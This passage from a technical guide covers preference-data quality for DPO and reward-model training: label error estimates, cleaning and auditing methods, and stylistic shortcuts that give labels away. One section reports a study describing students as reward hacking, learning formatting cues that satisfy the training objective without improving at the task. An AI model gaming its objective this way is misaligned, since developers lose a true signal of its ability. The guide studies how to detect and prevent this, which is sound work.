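Errors in one direction can bias the student in a way that random errors don't. Suppose every pair in a dataset has one confident response and one cautious response, and each style is better in half of the pairs. Two judges each mislabel 25% of the pairs. The first errs at random, so confident responses win half of its labels, as they should. The second errs only when the cautious response is better and mislabels half of those pairs, so confident responses win 75% of its labels. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to style alone would then give confidence a score of log 3, or about 1.10, instead of zero. The student learns that confidence is good in itself and, as with the earlier judge that favoured length, more data won't correct this.

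### Five public datasets and one reward model

Djuhera and colleagues checked the labels of the five datasets behind UltraMix. Two of them are UltraFeedback and the Tülu 3 preference set. The other three are smaller:

- ORPO is a collection of 44,218 high-scoring pairs from several open sources.
- HelpSteer2 has 10,681 prompts, and people rated the responses.
- Code-Preference-Pairs has more than 55,000 pairs, each consisting of a working program and a version with deliberate bugs.

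A judge model, Llama 3.3 70B, labelled only the prompts, rating each for task type, difficulty and clarity. A separate reward model, FsfairX, based on Llama 3 8B, scored the chosen and rejected responses in each pair. The chosen response scored higher in only 70 to 80% of pairs, except in the code dataset, where the share was higher, probably because a bug is easier to identify than a slight difference in helpfulness.

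These figures don't mean that 20 to 30% of the labels are wrong, because FsfairX makes mistakes too. Let *e* be the error rate of the labels, *r* that of the reward model and *d* the share of pairs on which they disagree. If the two kinds of error are independent, a disagreement means that exactly one of them is wrong:

$$d = e(1-r) + (1-e)\,r \quad\Rightarrow\quad e = \frac{d-r}{1-2r}$$

If the reward model disagrees with 25% of the labels, then 25% of the labels are wrong if the reward model is perfect, 19% if it is wrong on 10% of pairs, 8% if it is wrong on 20%, and none if it is wrong on 25%. Nobody knows FsfairX's error rate on these pairs. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, eight earlier open reward models matched real human preferences only 59 to 64% of the time on one demanding test, so an error rate of 20 or 25% is quite possible.

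FsfairX's errors may not be independent of the labelling errors either. It was trained partly on UltraFeedback, which also supplied many of the Tülu 3 pairs. Wherever FsfairX learned UltraFeedback's mistakes, it will agree with wrong labels, so its disagreement with the labels will understate how many are wrong. Djuhera and colleagues compared FsfairX with a second reward model on two of the datasets and found broadly similar score gaps, but the two models could share a bias.

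Some pairs have no single right answer. A widely used version of UltraFeedback reduces GPT-4's four separate ratings to one winner per prompt. *Helpful or Safe?* points out that when the more helpful response is the less safe one, picking a winner involves a choice of values. A reward model that weighs helpfulness and safety differently will disagree with the label without either being wrong.

### UltraMix

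Even a fallible reward model can be a useful filter. Djuhera and colleagues trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on each dataset, before and after removing the pairs on which FsfairX's ranking differed from the label. Removing these pairs raised the average score over 14 benchmarks by 0.5 to 1.5 points in all ten cases.

| Preference data | Llama, all pairs | Llama, disagreements removed | Qwen, all pairs | Qwen, disagreements removed |
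|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (student after SFT) | 50.1 | – | 56.6 | – |
| Tülu 3 | 54.0 | 54.9 | 59.6 | 60.5 |
| ORPO | 52.1 | 53.0 | 58.5 | 59.1 |
| UltraFeedback | 51.4 | 52.9 | 58.4 | 59.0 |
| HelpSteer2 | 50.4 | 51.4 | 57.0 | 58.6 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | 50.2 | 50.6 | 58.1 | 58.8 |
| UltraMix | – | 56.0 | – | 62.1 |

They built UltraMix in four steps:

1. Keep a pair if its prompt is well written and not very easy, and if FsfairX agrees with the label.
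2. In each dataset, drop the quarter of the remaining pairs whose chosen responses have the lowest scores. For the code dataset, drop the lowest 80%, so that code doesn't dominate.
3. Remove duplicate prompts, which leaves 170,000 pairs.
4. Add back 17,000 mathematics and code pairs, and then 3,000 pairs on reasoning and requests for information, because the filters had removed too many of these.

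About 81% of UltraMix's 190,000 pairs come from Tülu 3, so it is mostly a cleaned version of that dataset. It is smaller than Tülu 3 but gives better results on nearly every test.

| Benchmark | Llama, Tülu 3 | Llama, UltraMix | Qwen, Tülu 3 | Qwen, UltraMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 63.5 | 64.6 | 73.1 | 74.0 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 56.8 | 63.3 | 54.5 | 58.0 |
| BigBenchHard (reasoning) | 40.5 | 45.0 | 48.1 | 51.8 |
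| IFEval (following instructions) | 80.4 | 81.1 | 78.0 | 79.9 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.5 | 82.5 | 76.8 | 82.7 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 22.7 | 23.6 | 43.1 | 49.6 |
| HumanEval (coding) | 67.2 | 69.1 | 80.5 | 82.3 |
| Average of all 14 | 54.0 | 56.0 | 59.6 | 62.1 |

UltraMix also beat Tülu 3 on six other models, by 1.1 to 1.9 points. The gain on TruthfulQA may be inflated, because some of UltraFeedback's prompts come from that benchmark. Without TruthfulQA, UltraMix's lead shrinks from 2.1 to 1.7 points for Llama and hardly changes for Qwen.

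Checking the label was necessary but not enough on its own. When Djuhera and colleagues left out the FsfairX check and kept the other steps, the averages fell to 52.9 for Llama and 58.8 for Qwen, below those for unfiltered Tülu 3. When they merged the five datasets and applied only that check, the averages were lower still, at 51.7 for Llama and 57.8 for Qwen.

Selecting pairs with a large score gap worked less well than selecting pairs in which the chosen response scored higher. On HelpSteer3, a newer dataset, keeping the pairs on which FsfairX agreed with the label raised the averages by 0.7 and 0.4 points, while keeping only the 40% of pairs with the largest gaps lowered them by 1.1 and 0.7. The second filter probably discarded more data, which may explain part of the difference.

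### Which cleaning methods work

A team that finds a suspect label can remove the pair or flip the label. Yeh and Li compared 13 cleaning methods, several of which differ only in this choice. They cleaned four datasets with each method, trained Llama 3 8B on the cleaned data with SFT and DPO, and scored the trained models' responses with a reward model that was not used in the cleaning. The table gives the average scores for the untouched data and for nine of the methods. Higher scores are better, and the scale has no natural unit.

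| Cleaning method | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| GPT-4o disagrees: remove | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| GPT-4o disagrees: flip | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |
| Most of six reward models disagree: remove | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Most of six reward models disagree: flip | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| All six reward models disagree: remove | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |
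| All six reward models disagree: flip | 6.84 | 4.02 | 3.20 | 5.37 |
| Smallest reward gaps: remove | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
| Smallest reward gaps: flip | 5.25 | 4.11 | 6.13 | 5.21 |
| Keep only the most complex prompts | 6.72 | 4.00 | 7.03 | 6.52 |

Removing the pairs that most of the six reward models rejected gave the best score on all four datasets. Across the methods that Yeh and Li tested with both removal and flipping, removal scored higher in 16 of 20 comparisons.

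If 8% of the labels are wrong, a reward model is wrong on 20% of pairs, and the two disagree on 25%, the formula for disagreement implies that only about a quarter of the pairs flagged for disagreement have a wrong label. Flipping all the flagged labels makes every label match the reward model's choice, which raises the error rate from 8% to 20%. Removing the flagged pairs lowers the error rate to about 2%, but it also discards correctly labeled pairs that make up 18% of the dataset.

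A second reason is that many suspect pairs have poor prompts. Yeh and Li read 50 pairs that the majority vote had flagged in HelpSteer2, and many of the prompts were bare greetings, vague questions, or requests for product descriptions without any product data. Both responses to such a prompt tend to be generic or invented, so the pair isn't useful however it is labeled.

Voting helps because it filters out the mistakes of individual models. If six reward models were each wrong on 20% of pairs, and their errors were independent, at least four would reject a correct label only 1.7% of the time and a wrong label 90% of the time. Real reward models do worse because they have so much in common. Liu and colleagues found that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench, the leaderboard from which Yeh and Li chose their six, shared a base model or had very similar training data.

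In other settings, the majority vote with removal also improved the average score in 30 of 32 combinations of training algorithm and dataset, and in 15 of 20 combinations of base model and dataset. The five combinations of base model and dataset that did not improve all used UltraFeedback or HelpSteer2. UltraFeedback, whose labels came from GPT-4, also showed the smallest gain in the main experiment, so the method may help less with synthetic labels than with human ones.

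Yeh and Li suggest removing 20 to 30% of the data when a method needs a fixed share, but their own results on UltraFeedback are evidence against a universal figure. Removing the 10, 20, 30 or 40% of pairs with the smallest reward gaps lowered the average score from 4.11 with the untouched data to 3.99, 3.89, 3.84 and 3.73 respectively.

A reward model scored the responses in these experiments, and it may share preferences with the reward models that cleaned the data. GPT-4o's ratings gave some independent support. On 200 prompts per dataset, it rated the responses of the model trained on majority-cleaned data as better or equal 65 to 77% of the time. Ties count in the model's favour, so a model that was only equally good would also score above 50%. None of the four datasets has known correct labels, so it is unclear how many errors any of the methods caught.

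### How people and models curated SynPref-40M

The main alternative to automatic cleaning is to have people check some of the pairs and use their verdicts to guide the models that check the rest. Liu and colleagues curated SynPref-40M this way in two stages.

The first stage covered about one million pairs in eight rounds. For each pair, a model wrote a short brief on the type of task, how objective and controversial the choice was, what a user would want from a response, and how to judge the pair. Human annotators corrected the brief and chose the better response. They had to check factual claims with a search engine and have code run. They could consult other models but had to make the final decision themselves. Their verdicts formed a "gold" set for testing, while models labelled a "silver" set for training.

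Each round began by training a reward model on the silver set and testing it on the gold set. For each gold pair that the reward model got wrong, the pipeline then fetched eight similar new pairs. For each one that the reward model got right with confidence *p*, it fetched 8(1 − p), rounded up, which is four pairs at 60% confidence and one at 90%. Several language models labelled the new pairs, with similar gold pairs in the prompt as examples. Each model answered repeatedly, and the pipeline combined each model's answers before combining the results across models.

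The second stage processed the remaining tens of millions of pairs without human work. A pair was kept if the best reward model from the first stage agreed with its existing label. Otherwise, language models judged the pair, again with gold examples in the prompt. Another filter used a second reward model, trained only on human-verified pairs. It kept a pair if the label matched this model's preference and that of either the language models or the first reward model. About five million pairs passed this filter without new labelling. The second stage can miss a mistake in the original label if the reward model makes the same one.

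Liu and colleagues reran the first round without parts of the process to see which ones mattered. Labelling by language models alone improved the final reward model by 0.1 points, which could be noise. Human labelling improved it by 2.3 points. Adding similar gold pairs to the language models' prompts improved the reward model by 0.9 points over plain model labelling and required almost no extra resources.

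The human labels were only as good as the annotators' working conditions:

| What the annotators had | Reward model's average score |
|---|---|
| No human labelling | 71.0 |
| Only the conversation and the two responses | 71.4 |
| The brief as well | 72.1 |
| The brief, search engines, code execution and other models | 74.2 |

Annotators who saw only the text added 0.4 points, while those with the full set of tools added 3.2. A person's quick reading is evidently not much better than a model's judgment.

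Liu and colleagues disagree with Yeh and Li about flipping labels. They took pairs from the 14 million they had discarded, reversed the labels and added them to the training data. The average score of their 8-billion-parameter reward model rose from 85.8 to 88.6. The two results may be compatible. Flipping beats removal only if more than half of the flagged labels are wrong, and a pair that fails several checks based on careful human work is more likely to be mislabelled than one flagged by a single model. Liu and colleagues were also training a reward model rather than a student with DPO.

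### Correcting many synthetic labels with a few human ones

A small set of human labels can also correct the training itself, without anyone having to find the individual errors. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models*, developed such a method for models that generate images. They start with *N* pairs that all have a synthetic label ẑ. People have also labelled a random *n* of them, and *z* is the human label. With ℓ for the DPO loss on one pair, the corrected loss is

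$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{all pairs}} \ell(\hat z) \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{human-labelled}} \bigl[\ell(z) - \ell(\hat z)\bigr]$$

The first term is the average loss when the synthetic labels are treated as correct. The second is the average change in loss, on the pairs that people labelled, when the human label replaces the synthetic one. Because those pairs are a random sample, the two averages of ℓ(ẑ) cancel in expectation, leaving the loss that human labels on every pair would have given, however biased the synthetic labeller is.

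The correction can also be written as a change to the labels. With 1 meaning that the second image is better and 0 that the first is, an unchecked pair keeps its synthetic label, and a checked pair gets the target

$$\hat z + \frac{N}{n}\,(z-\hat z)$$

If people have checked a quarter of the pairs, N/n is 4. When the synthetic label is 0 and the human label is 1, the target becomes 4, to correct the error in that pair and compensate for three similar errors in unchecked pairs. When the two labels agree, the target stays equal to the synthetic label.

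In the main experiment, Pham and colleagues used 5,000 pairs of images, of which 1,250 had human labels. Qwen2.5-VL, a model that processes images and text, labelled the rest and agreed with people on 83% of them. Its errors favoured images with a coherent style, while people gave more weight to photographic realism. The table shows the trained models' PickScore, an automatic measure of how much people like an image, for two versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion.

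| Labels used in training | SD 1.5 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|
| 1,250 human | 21.76 | 22.57 |
| 1,250 human and 3,750 synthetic, simply mixed | 21.71 | 22.61 |
| The same labels with the correction | 21.91 | 22.83 |
| 5,000 human | 21.88 | 22.84 |

The differences are small, but repeated runs varied by less than 0.02. Without the correction, adding three times as many synthetic labels to the human ones improved results almost not at all, and made them slightly worse with SD 1.5. With the correction, the same labels did about as well as 5,000 human ones. In a blind comparison that excluded ties, human raters preferred the corrected model's images to those of the model trained without the correction 54% of the time overall, and 57% of the time for visual quality.

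On a second dataset, where the synthetic labels agreed with people 93% of the time, the correction gained only 0.02 to 0.03 points, as expected with less bias to remove. On the first dataset, label smoothing, a common remedy that assumes labels are flipped at random, did worse than the correction.

The method has two requirements that are easy to break. The human-labelled pairs must be a random sample of the dataset, not just the easy or interesting ones. The synthetic labeller must not have learned from those human labels, or it will seem more accurate on them than elsewhere and the correction will be too small. When the image generator supplied its own synthetic labels during training, the correction raised its PickScore only from 21.79 to 21.84. The derivation also applies to text, but these experiments tested it only on images.

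### Auditing a dataset with 800 pairs

The most direct way to find a dataset's error rate is to draw pairs at random and have people judge them. For an error rate *p* and a margin *m* at 95% confidence, the number of pairs needed is

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{m^2} = \frac{3.84 \times 0.25 \times 0.75}{0.03^2} \approx 800$$

If about a quarter of the labels are wrong, checking 800 pairs is enough to estimate the error rate to within three percentage points. The number of pairs needed hardly depends on the dataset's size. It is 741 for a dataset of 10,000 pairs, 797 for 200,000 and 800 for 40 million. The margin of error matters much more, since a 5-point margin requires about 290 pairs and a 1-point margin about 7,200. At Lambert's estimate of $1 to $10 or more per human preference, auditing 800 pairs costs roughly $800 to $8,000 or more.

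The auditors shouldn't see the existing label, and the responses should appear in random order. They also need a way to record a tie, because a near-identical pair with an arbitrary winner is a different problem from a wrong label. Given Liu and colleagues' results, they should be able to use search engines and run code.

Auditors also make mistakes, which inflate the measured rate of wrong labels. If 10% of the labels are wrong and the auditors are wrong on 15% of pairs, they will disagree with 22% of the labels. A second auditor makes it possible to correct for this. Two auditors who err independently at the same rate *a* disagree with each other on 2a(1 − a) of pairs, so disagreement on 25.5% implies that *a* is 15%. Putting 0.22 and 0.15 into the earlier formula for *e* recovers the true 10%, although the margin of error grows by about 40%.

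The wrong labels are worth reading individually because they can show that the judge consistently favours one kind of response. Suppose the auditors find 200 wrong labels, and in each pair one response sounds more confident than the other. If confidence is unrelated to quality and the errors are random, about 100 of the wrong labels should favour the confident response, give or take 14. A count of 140 would be strong evidence that the judge is biased. The auditors can do the same count for any property they record, including length, formatting and which model wrote the response.

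An overall rate can also hide a problem in one category. If 5% of the dataset is about safety, a random sample of 800 pairs will contain only about 40 safety pairs, and an estimate of 25% from those would have a margin of error of 13 points either way. A category that matters on its own needs its own sample of about 800 pairs to get the same three-point margin.

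## Finding stylistic shortcuts that give away the label

Even if every label in a dataset is right, the student can learn something other than quality. Suppose the larger of two models writes the better response to every prompt and also uses more bullet points. The loss doesn't distinguish between these two differences, and adding bullet points is much easier to learn than answering well. The student may just learn to tell the two generators apart and copy the larger one's surface style.

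*Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues, 2026) works out how much a stylistic feature reveals about the label when the same two models generate the whole dataset and the larger model's response is always labelled as chosen.

### How well one feature predicts the label

Take a feature *f* that a response either has (1) or lacks (0). Someone who sees only this feature could guess the label by picking the response that has it, and tossing a coin if both or neither do. The accuracy of this guess is

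$$\mathrm{Acc}_f = P(f_c > f_r) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(f_c = f_r)$$

where f_c and f_r are the feature's values in the chosen and rejected responses. If the feature is more common in rejected responses, the guesser picks the response without it, so Acc_f is never below 1/2. For a spurious feature it should be exactly 1/2. The feature can be as common as it likes, provided that it is equally common on both sides.

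Let p_c and p_r be the rates at which the two generators show the feature. Write *A* for the probability that only the chosen response has it and *B* for the probability that only the rejected one does. All other pairs are ties, so

$$\mathrm{Acc}_f = A + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-A-B) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(A-B)$$

Pairs in which both responses have the feature add equally to p_c and p_r, which means that A − B = p_c − p_r. Allowing for either direction, this gives

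$$\mathrm{Acc}_f = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

Curci and colleagues reach this formula by assuming that the two responses are independent. The derivation above doesn't need that assumption, which is useful because a prompt that asks for a list makes bullet points more likely in both responses.

Now suppose the larger model uses bullet points in 80% of its responses and the smaller one in 30%. If the responses are independent, the pairs divide as follows:

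| | Rejected has bullets | Rejected has none |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen has bullets | 24% | 56% |
| Chosen has none | 6% | 14% |

The guesser is right outright on 56% of pairs and on half of the 38% that are ties, for a total of 75%. The formula gives the same total, because half of the 50-point gap is 25 points.

The coin tosses make the shortcut look weaker than it is, because when only one response has bullets, that response is chosen 90% of the time. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to this feature alone would give bullet points a score of log(56/6), about 2.23. The judge that favoured the longer response 70% of the time produced a score of only 0.85.

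More pairs from the same two generators won't change the 75%, because the rates of 80% and 30% are properties of the generators. A larger dataset only makes the estimate more precise.

*Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger et al., 2026) analyses DPO on a simplified student and also finds that unlimited data does not remove the problem. It identifies two ways for the student to pick up a spurious feature. One is a difference in averages, which Acc_f measures, and the other is a correlation between the feature and real quality, which Acc_f can miss. For example, if the chosen response tends to be longer when it is much better and shorter when it is only slightly better, length may not predict the label overall. But as the student learns to recognise quality, the pairs with large quality gaps count for less in the loss, and the remaining pairs teach it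 to prefer short responses.

### Why each kind of prompt needs its own check

Shortcuts can also cancel out across a dataset. Suppose half of the prompts are chat and half are mathematics. In chat, the larger model uses bullet points in 80% of its responses and the smaller one in 30%, while in mathematics the rates are reversed. Each model uses bullets in 55% of its responses overall, so Acc_f is 50%, no better than chance, even though it is 75% within each half. The student can easily distinguish mathematics problems from chat messages, so it can learn to add bullets in one and avoid them in the other.

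In real preference data, the surface patterns that separate chosen from rejected responses differ by subject. *UNMASK* (2026) found that the strongest pattern in mathematics was the phrase "let me help you solve this step by step", which multiplied the odds that a response was chosen by 22.7. In questions about facts, section headers multiplied the odds by 2.8. For prompts that demand precise instruction-following, none of 95 candidate patterns was statistically significant. In another category, much longer responses were more likely to be rejected, and a single check of length across the whole dataset could have missed this pattern.

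### Single pairs of generators against a judged pool

To test whether these shortcuts matter, Curci and colleagues started from the preference set for the 1-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, in which a judge had ranked responses from many models. They kept the prompts but had a fixed pair of models from one family write new responses, and always labeled the larger model's response as chosen. They did this with five pairs of models and trained each student for 1,000 steps, with 128 preference pairs per step.

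The original judged set raised OLMo2-1B's average score on four benchmarks by 4.80 points, from 38.75. The single pairs lowered it by 0.14 points on average. The last column below shows the average results over seven benchmarks for four other student models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters.

| Source of the responses | Chosen is longer | Median length difference (characters) | Change for OLMo2-1B | Change for four other students |
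|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many models and a judge | 55% | +64 | +4.8 | +2.5 |
| Qwen3 4B over 0.6B | 82% | +510 | +0.5 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3 32B over 0.6B | 81% | +524 | +0.7 | +0.1 |
| Gemma 2 27B over 9B | 87% | +723 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| OLMo 2 7B over 1B | 48% | 0 | −0.9 | +0.5 |
| OLMo 2 32B over 1B | 44% | −8 | −0.4 | +1.0 |

Length gives away most of the labels in the Qwen3 and Gemma pairs, but it can't fully explain the poor results, because the two OLMo 2 pairs have almost no length gap and still did far worse than the judged set.

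Curci and colleagues therefore looked for other giveaways. They recorded 11 formatting features of responses to GSM8K's school mathematics problems, including bold text, numbered lists, boxed answers and the number of LaTeX symbols. They left out length. They then used a logistic regression to tell chosen from rejected responses using these features alone. Its AUROC, the probability that it scores a random chosen response above a random rejected one, was 83% for an OLMo 2 pair, compared with 50% for guessing. It was 100% for a second pair, which they picked to show how extreme the problem can get.

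The training runs also suggest that students learned shortcuts. Students trained on single-pair data ranked the chosen response above the rejected one about 27 percentage points more often, without a matching improvement on benchmarks. Curci and colleagues interpret this as reward hacking, meaning that the student satisfies the training objective without getting better at the task. But a clear difference in quality would also make pairs easier to rank, and a judge's labels contain errors that no student should be able to predict.

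They did not show that the formatting caused the poor results. That would require removing the features and retraining, which they considered impractical because the relevant features vary by subject and nobody can list them all in advance.

At least two other explanations remain possible. The first is that some of the rejected responses were too good. OLMo2-1B-Instruct, which wrote the rejected responses in two pairs, solves 67% of GSM8K problems, and Gemma 2 9B, which wrote them in a third, solves 80%. The OLMo2-1B student solved 52% before training. DPO lowers the probability of rejected responses relative to chosen ones, so it may push a student away from answers better than its own. These three pairs are also the only ones that made OLMo2-1B worse, although the other students don't show the same pattern.

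The second is the learning rate. Rates that worked well for the judged data did serious damage to students trained on single pairs, so Curci and colleagues had to extend their search to lower ones. They see this sensitivity as further evidence of a problem with the data. However, some earlier runs, including the first ones with Qwen3 4B and 0.6B, used only the original rates and may make single pairs look worse than they are.

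### What nine generators recovered

If fixed generators are the problem, using a more varied set should help, even without a judge. In a pool, a feature's accuracy depends on the average gap in rates across all generator pairs. If equal numbers of pairs have gaps of +50, −20 and 0 points, the average is +10 and Acc_f falls to 55%. The average gap for length won't reach zero if better models do tend to write longer answers.

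Curci and colleagues tested this with nine generators, divided into three tiers by benchmark score. For each prompt, they drew two tiers at random and one model from each, then labeled the response from the higher-tier model as preferred.

| Student | Average of single pairs | Nine generators | Judged pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | +0.55 | +1.45 | +3.18 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +0.82 | +2.00 | +3.83 |
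| Qwen1.5 4B | +0.15 | +0.54 | +2.64 |
| Mistral 7B | +0.14 | +0.06 | +0.52 |

Three of the four students did better with the nine generators than with single pairs, but none did nearly as well as with the judged set. The improvement over single pairs comes entirely from IFEval, the test of instruction-following. On the other six benchmarks, the four students gained an average of 0.1 points with the nine generators and 0.2 with single pairs.

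The design may explain why the recovery was so limited. Models in the top tier always won and those in the bottom tier always lost, so only the middle tier appeared on both sides. A student that could recognise all nine models could still predict every label. When a judge picks the winner, the same model can win on one prompt and lose on the next, so recognising it is much less useful.

### Why one pair was enough for Olmo 3

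Olmo 3 Instruct is a counterexample to any general rule against single pairs. Its strong-and-weak pairs came from Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B, and Curci and colleagues used the same two models in one of their pairs, also with reasoning turned off. Yet Olmo 3's student gained about as much from this data as from judged pairs. Several differences might account for this:

- Olmo 3's student was a 7B model fresh from SFT. Apart from OLMo2-1B, Curci and colleagues' students were older models that their developers had already released for chat.
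- The prompts were different, and Ettinger and colleagues filtered the chosen responses.
- They tuned the number of pairs as well as the learning rate, whereas Curci and colleagues always trained for 1,000 steps.
- The benchmarks were different. Ettinger and colleagues observed that longer answers help on reasoning tasks, so a student that learns to write more could score higher on their mathematics tests even if length is a shortcut.

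No experiment has varied these one at a time. The two results do agree on instruction-following, where single pairs were weak. Olmo 3's student lost 4.6 points on IFEval after training on the Qwen3 pairs alone. For three of the four students in the table above, the judged set raised IFEval scores by 9 to 14 points, while the single pairs raised them by less than 3. A team that relies on one pair of generators should test instruction-following separately, because gains in mathematics can hide a loss there.

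### When responses from other models make a student less safe

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) seem to give the opposite advice in *More is Less*. They warn that preference data from several models can make a student less safe than data from the student alone. They trained six students with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 10,000 safety prompts, using different sources for the two responses, and gave each student 100 harmful requests. GPT-4o rated the answers for harm from 1 to 5, and every 5 counted as a successful attack. A second measure used keywords. The table shows averages over the six students, and lower is safer.

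| Chosen and rejected responses | Attack success, GPT-4o | Attack success, keywords |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset's human-preferred response over the student's own | 57% | 86% |
| Larger open model's over the student's own | 55% | 85% |
| GPT-4o's over the student's own | 54% | 77% |
| Best and worst from six small models | 28% | 63% |
| Original pairs with human labels | 26% | 74% |
| Best and worst from 11 models, including GPT-4o | 22% | 36% |
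| Best and worst of the student's own | 14% | 54% |

The first three rows, all fixed pairings, are far worse than the rest. In these pairings, the other source always wins and the student always loses, so any difference between their writing predicts the label. In the rows for the two pools and for the student's own responses, a reward model picked the winner and the loser. On this reading, the two papers mostly agree, and the number of models matters less than whether a response's author predicts its label.

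The fixed pairings were also made without checking which response was safer. If the student refused a harmful request and GPT-4o gave a partial answer, training on the pair taught the student not to refuse. Some of the damage may therefore come from wrong labels instead of style, and the experiment doesn't separate the two.

GPT-4o still rated all six students safer after training on their own responses than after training on either pool, but the keyword measure puts the pool of 11 models ahead. GPT-4o's ratings are probably more reliable because they reflect what the answer says. Even so, the advantage of a student's own responses is less certain than the harm from fixed pairings, because both measures show that harm.

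The training curves also suggest a shortcut. When GPT-4o's responses were always chosen, the loss fell almost to zero within the first few steps, but it fell slowly with the student's own responses. A linear classifier could separate GPT-4o's responses from the student's almost perfectly. Across all the datasets, students were safest when the classifier was moderately successful. Wang and colleagues suggest that if chosen and rejected responses are too hard to separate, the safety signal may be too weak to learn from.

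They then tried to remove the shortcut from the pairs with human-preferred responses. Attack success was 51% before any change. Matching the average lengths of chosen and rejected responses gave 49%, keeping only pairs with equal relevance to the prompt gave 53%, and stripping out list symbols and stray markers gave 60%. With 100 test requests, even the largest of these changes could be due to chance. Either the student was using features that had not been removed, or the labels themselves were the problem.

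### Running a style-only classifier before training

Both papers used a classifier to explain a failure after it had happened. A team can run one before training, at almost no cost:

1. Take a few thousand pairs from each category of prompt.
2. For each response, record its length and its formatting, such as bullets, headers, bold text, LaTeX symbols and common opening phrases. Leave out anything that measures whether the answer is right.
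3. Put the two responses in random order and train a logistic regression to predict the chosen one from the differences between their features.
4. Measure its accuracy on prompts that it did not see in training, and calculate Acc_f for each feature separately.

With 2,500 test pairs per category, the standard error is at most one percentage point. If several models generate the responses, the team should also count how often each one wins. When a model wins 95% of its pairs, its whole style predicts the label, including features that aren't on the list.

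Nobody has established what accuracy is too high. For reference, the chosen response is longer 55% of the time in the judged OLMo 2 set and 81 to 87% of the time in the Qwen3 and Gemma pairs. An accuracy near 50% doesn't guarantee that the data is free of stylistic shortcuts, because the test covers only the listed features.

High accuracy isn't always a fault. If a user asks for three bullet points and only the larger model provides them, the bullets are part of why its response is better. Curci and colleagues argue that a format the task requires would appear in both responses and so wouldn't predict the label, but this assumes that the weaker model follows the instruction. The team has to read some of the pairs to find out whether the formatting is a shortcut or a real difference in quality.

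### Removing the shortcut

Changing the loss is the easiest remedy for length. Ordinary DPO adds up the shifts in log-probability over all of a response's tokens, so long responses can produce larger totals. If training raises every token's log-probability by 0.01, a chosen response of 400 tokens gains 4 and a rejected one of 100 tokens gains 1. The loss falls even though the student favours neither response token for token. The length-normalised loss divides each total by the number of tokens:

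$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\frac{s(y_c)}{|y_c|} - \frac{s(y_r)}{|y_r|}\right]\right)$$

Here |y| is the length of response *y* in tokens, and both shifts in the example become 0.01. This removes the automatic reward for length but not the other differences between the generators. Curci and colleagues used this loss in all their runs, but the single pairs still did badly.

Ettinger and colleagues changed the data instead. In a fifth of the response pairs from Qwen3 32B and 0.6B, the chosen response was at least 564 tokens longer than the rejected one. For the chat and multi-turn parts of Olmo 3 Instruct's set, they kept only pairs in which the two responses differed by at most 100 tokens. The trained model wrote shorter answers and at first scored lower on some mathematics tests, but it was better after reinforcement learning.

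Filtering can remove a lot of data. In the bullet-point example, a team would have to discard 50 of every 56 pairs in which only the chosen response has bullets. This would lower Acc_f to 50% but remove half the dataset, and it would address only one feature.

Another option is to write the two responses to match from the start. *VaPR* (2025), on models that process images and text, describes editing specific parts of the chosen response to make the rejected one. This kept the two similar in style and length even when they were long. Geng and colleagues' experiment with headers suggests why this should work. When both responses had three headers, the number of headers the student wrote hardly changed. But an editing model may leave traces of its own, so edited pairs need the classifier test too.

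A team can also add pairs that teach the student to ignore style. In tie training, which Moya, Semendinger and colleagues proposed, the two responses are equally good and differ only in a spurious feature, and a coin toss decides the label. If *m* is the gap between the student's scores for the two versions, the average loss is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[\log\sigma(m) + \log\sigma(-m)\bigr]$$

The loss is smallest, at 0.693, when *m* is zero. A student that scores the bulleted version 2 points higher has a loss of 1.127, and training pushes the gap back towards zero.

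*Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better* summarises a small test in which tie training worked. A 1B Llama model learned to choose between two hotels from data in which the street numbers also hinted at which hotel was better. When the test data removed or reversed that clue, the model did much better with tie training than with ordinary DPO.

Training on ties takes extra compute, and a tie teaches the student nothing if it already scores both responses equally. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) therefore train on the original pairs first and then pick the ties with the largest score gaps, which requires only the probabilities that the student and the reference model assign to each response. In their experiments, this reduced reliance on the feature about as much as random selection did, with fewer ties. A team using this method still has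 to know which features to vary, and to vary them without changing the quality of the response.

*Style-Debiased DPO* (Yamamoto and Kawahara, 2026) corrects for stylistic differences without having to name them. The paper trained a model on facts from a set of documents, with reference answers as chosen and the model's own answers as rejected. About two-thirds of the rejected answers were factually correct and differed from the chosen ones only in style. A judge model identified these pairs, and their labels were reversed. If a share *p* of the pairs contains a real factual difference, each reversed pair gets a weight of p/(1 − p). For example, with two factual pairs and three style-only pairs, the weight is 2/3. The pushes towards the reference style then add up to 2 − 3 × 2/3 = 0, while the factual differences still affect training. This version improved accuracy, while ordinary DPO on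 the same answers did not.

The cancellation is exact only at the start of training, and only if the difference in style is the same in every pair. A fixed pair of generators produces nearly the same difference within one kind of prompt but not across kinds, so a team using this method on a general dataset would have to balance the weights separately for each category, such as chat or mathematics.

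## Measuring and keeping diversity in prompts, responses and the trained model

Every pair in a dataset can have the right label and no stylistic giveaway, and the dataset can still be repetitive. Diversity is a property of a set of texts, so a team has to measure it on whole sets. Three of them can lose it separately:

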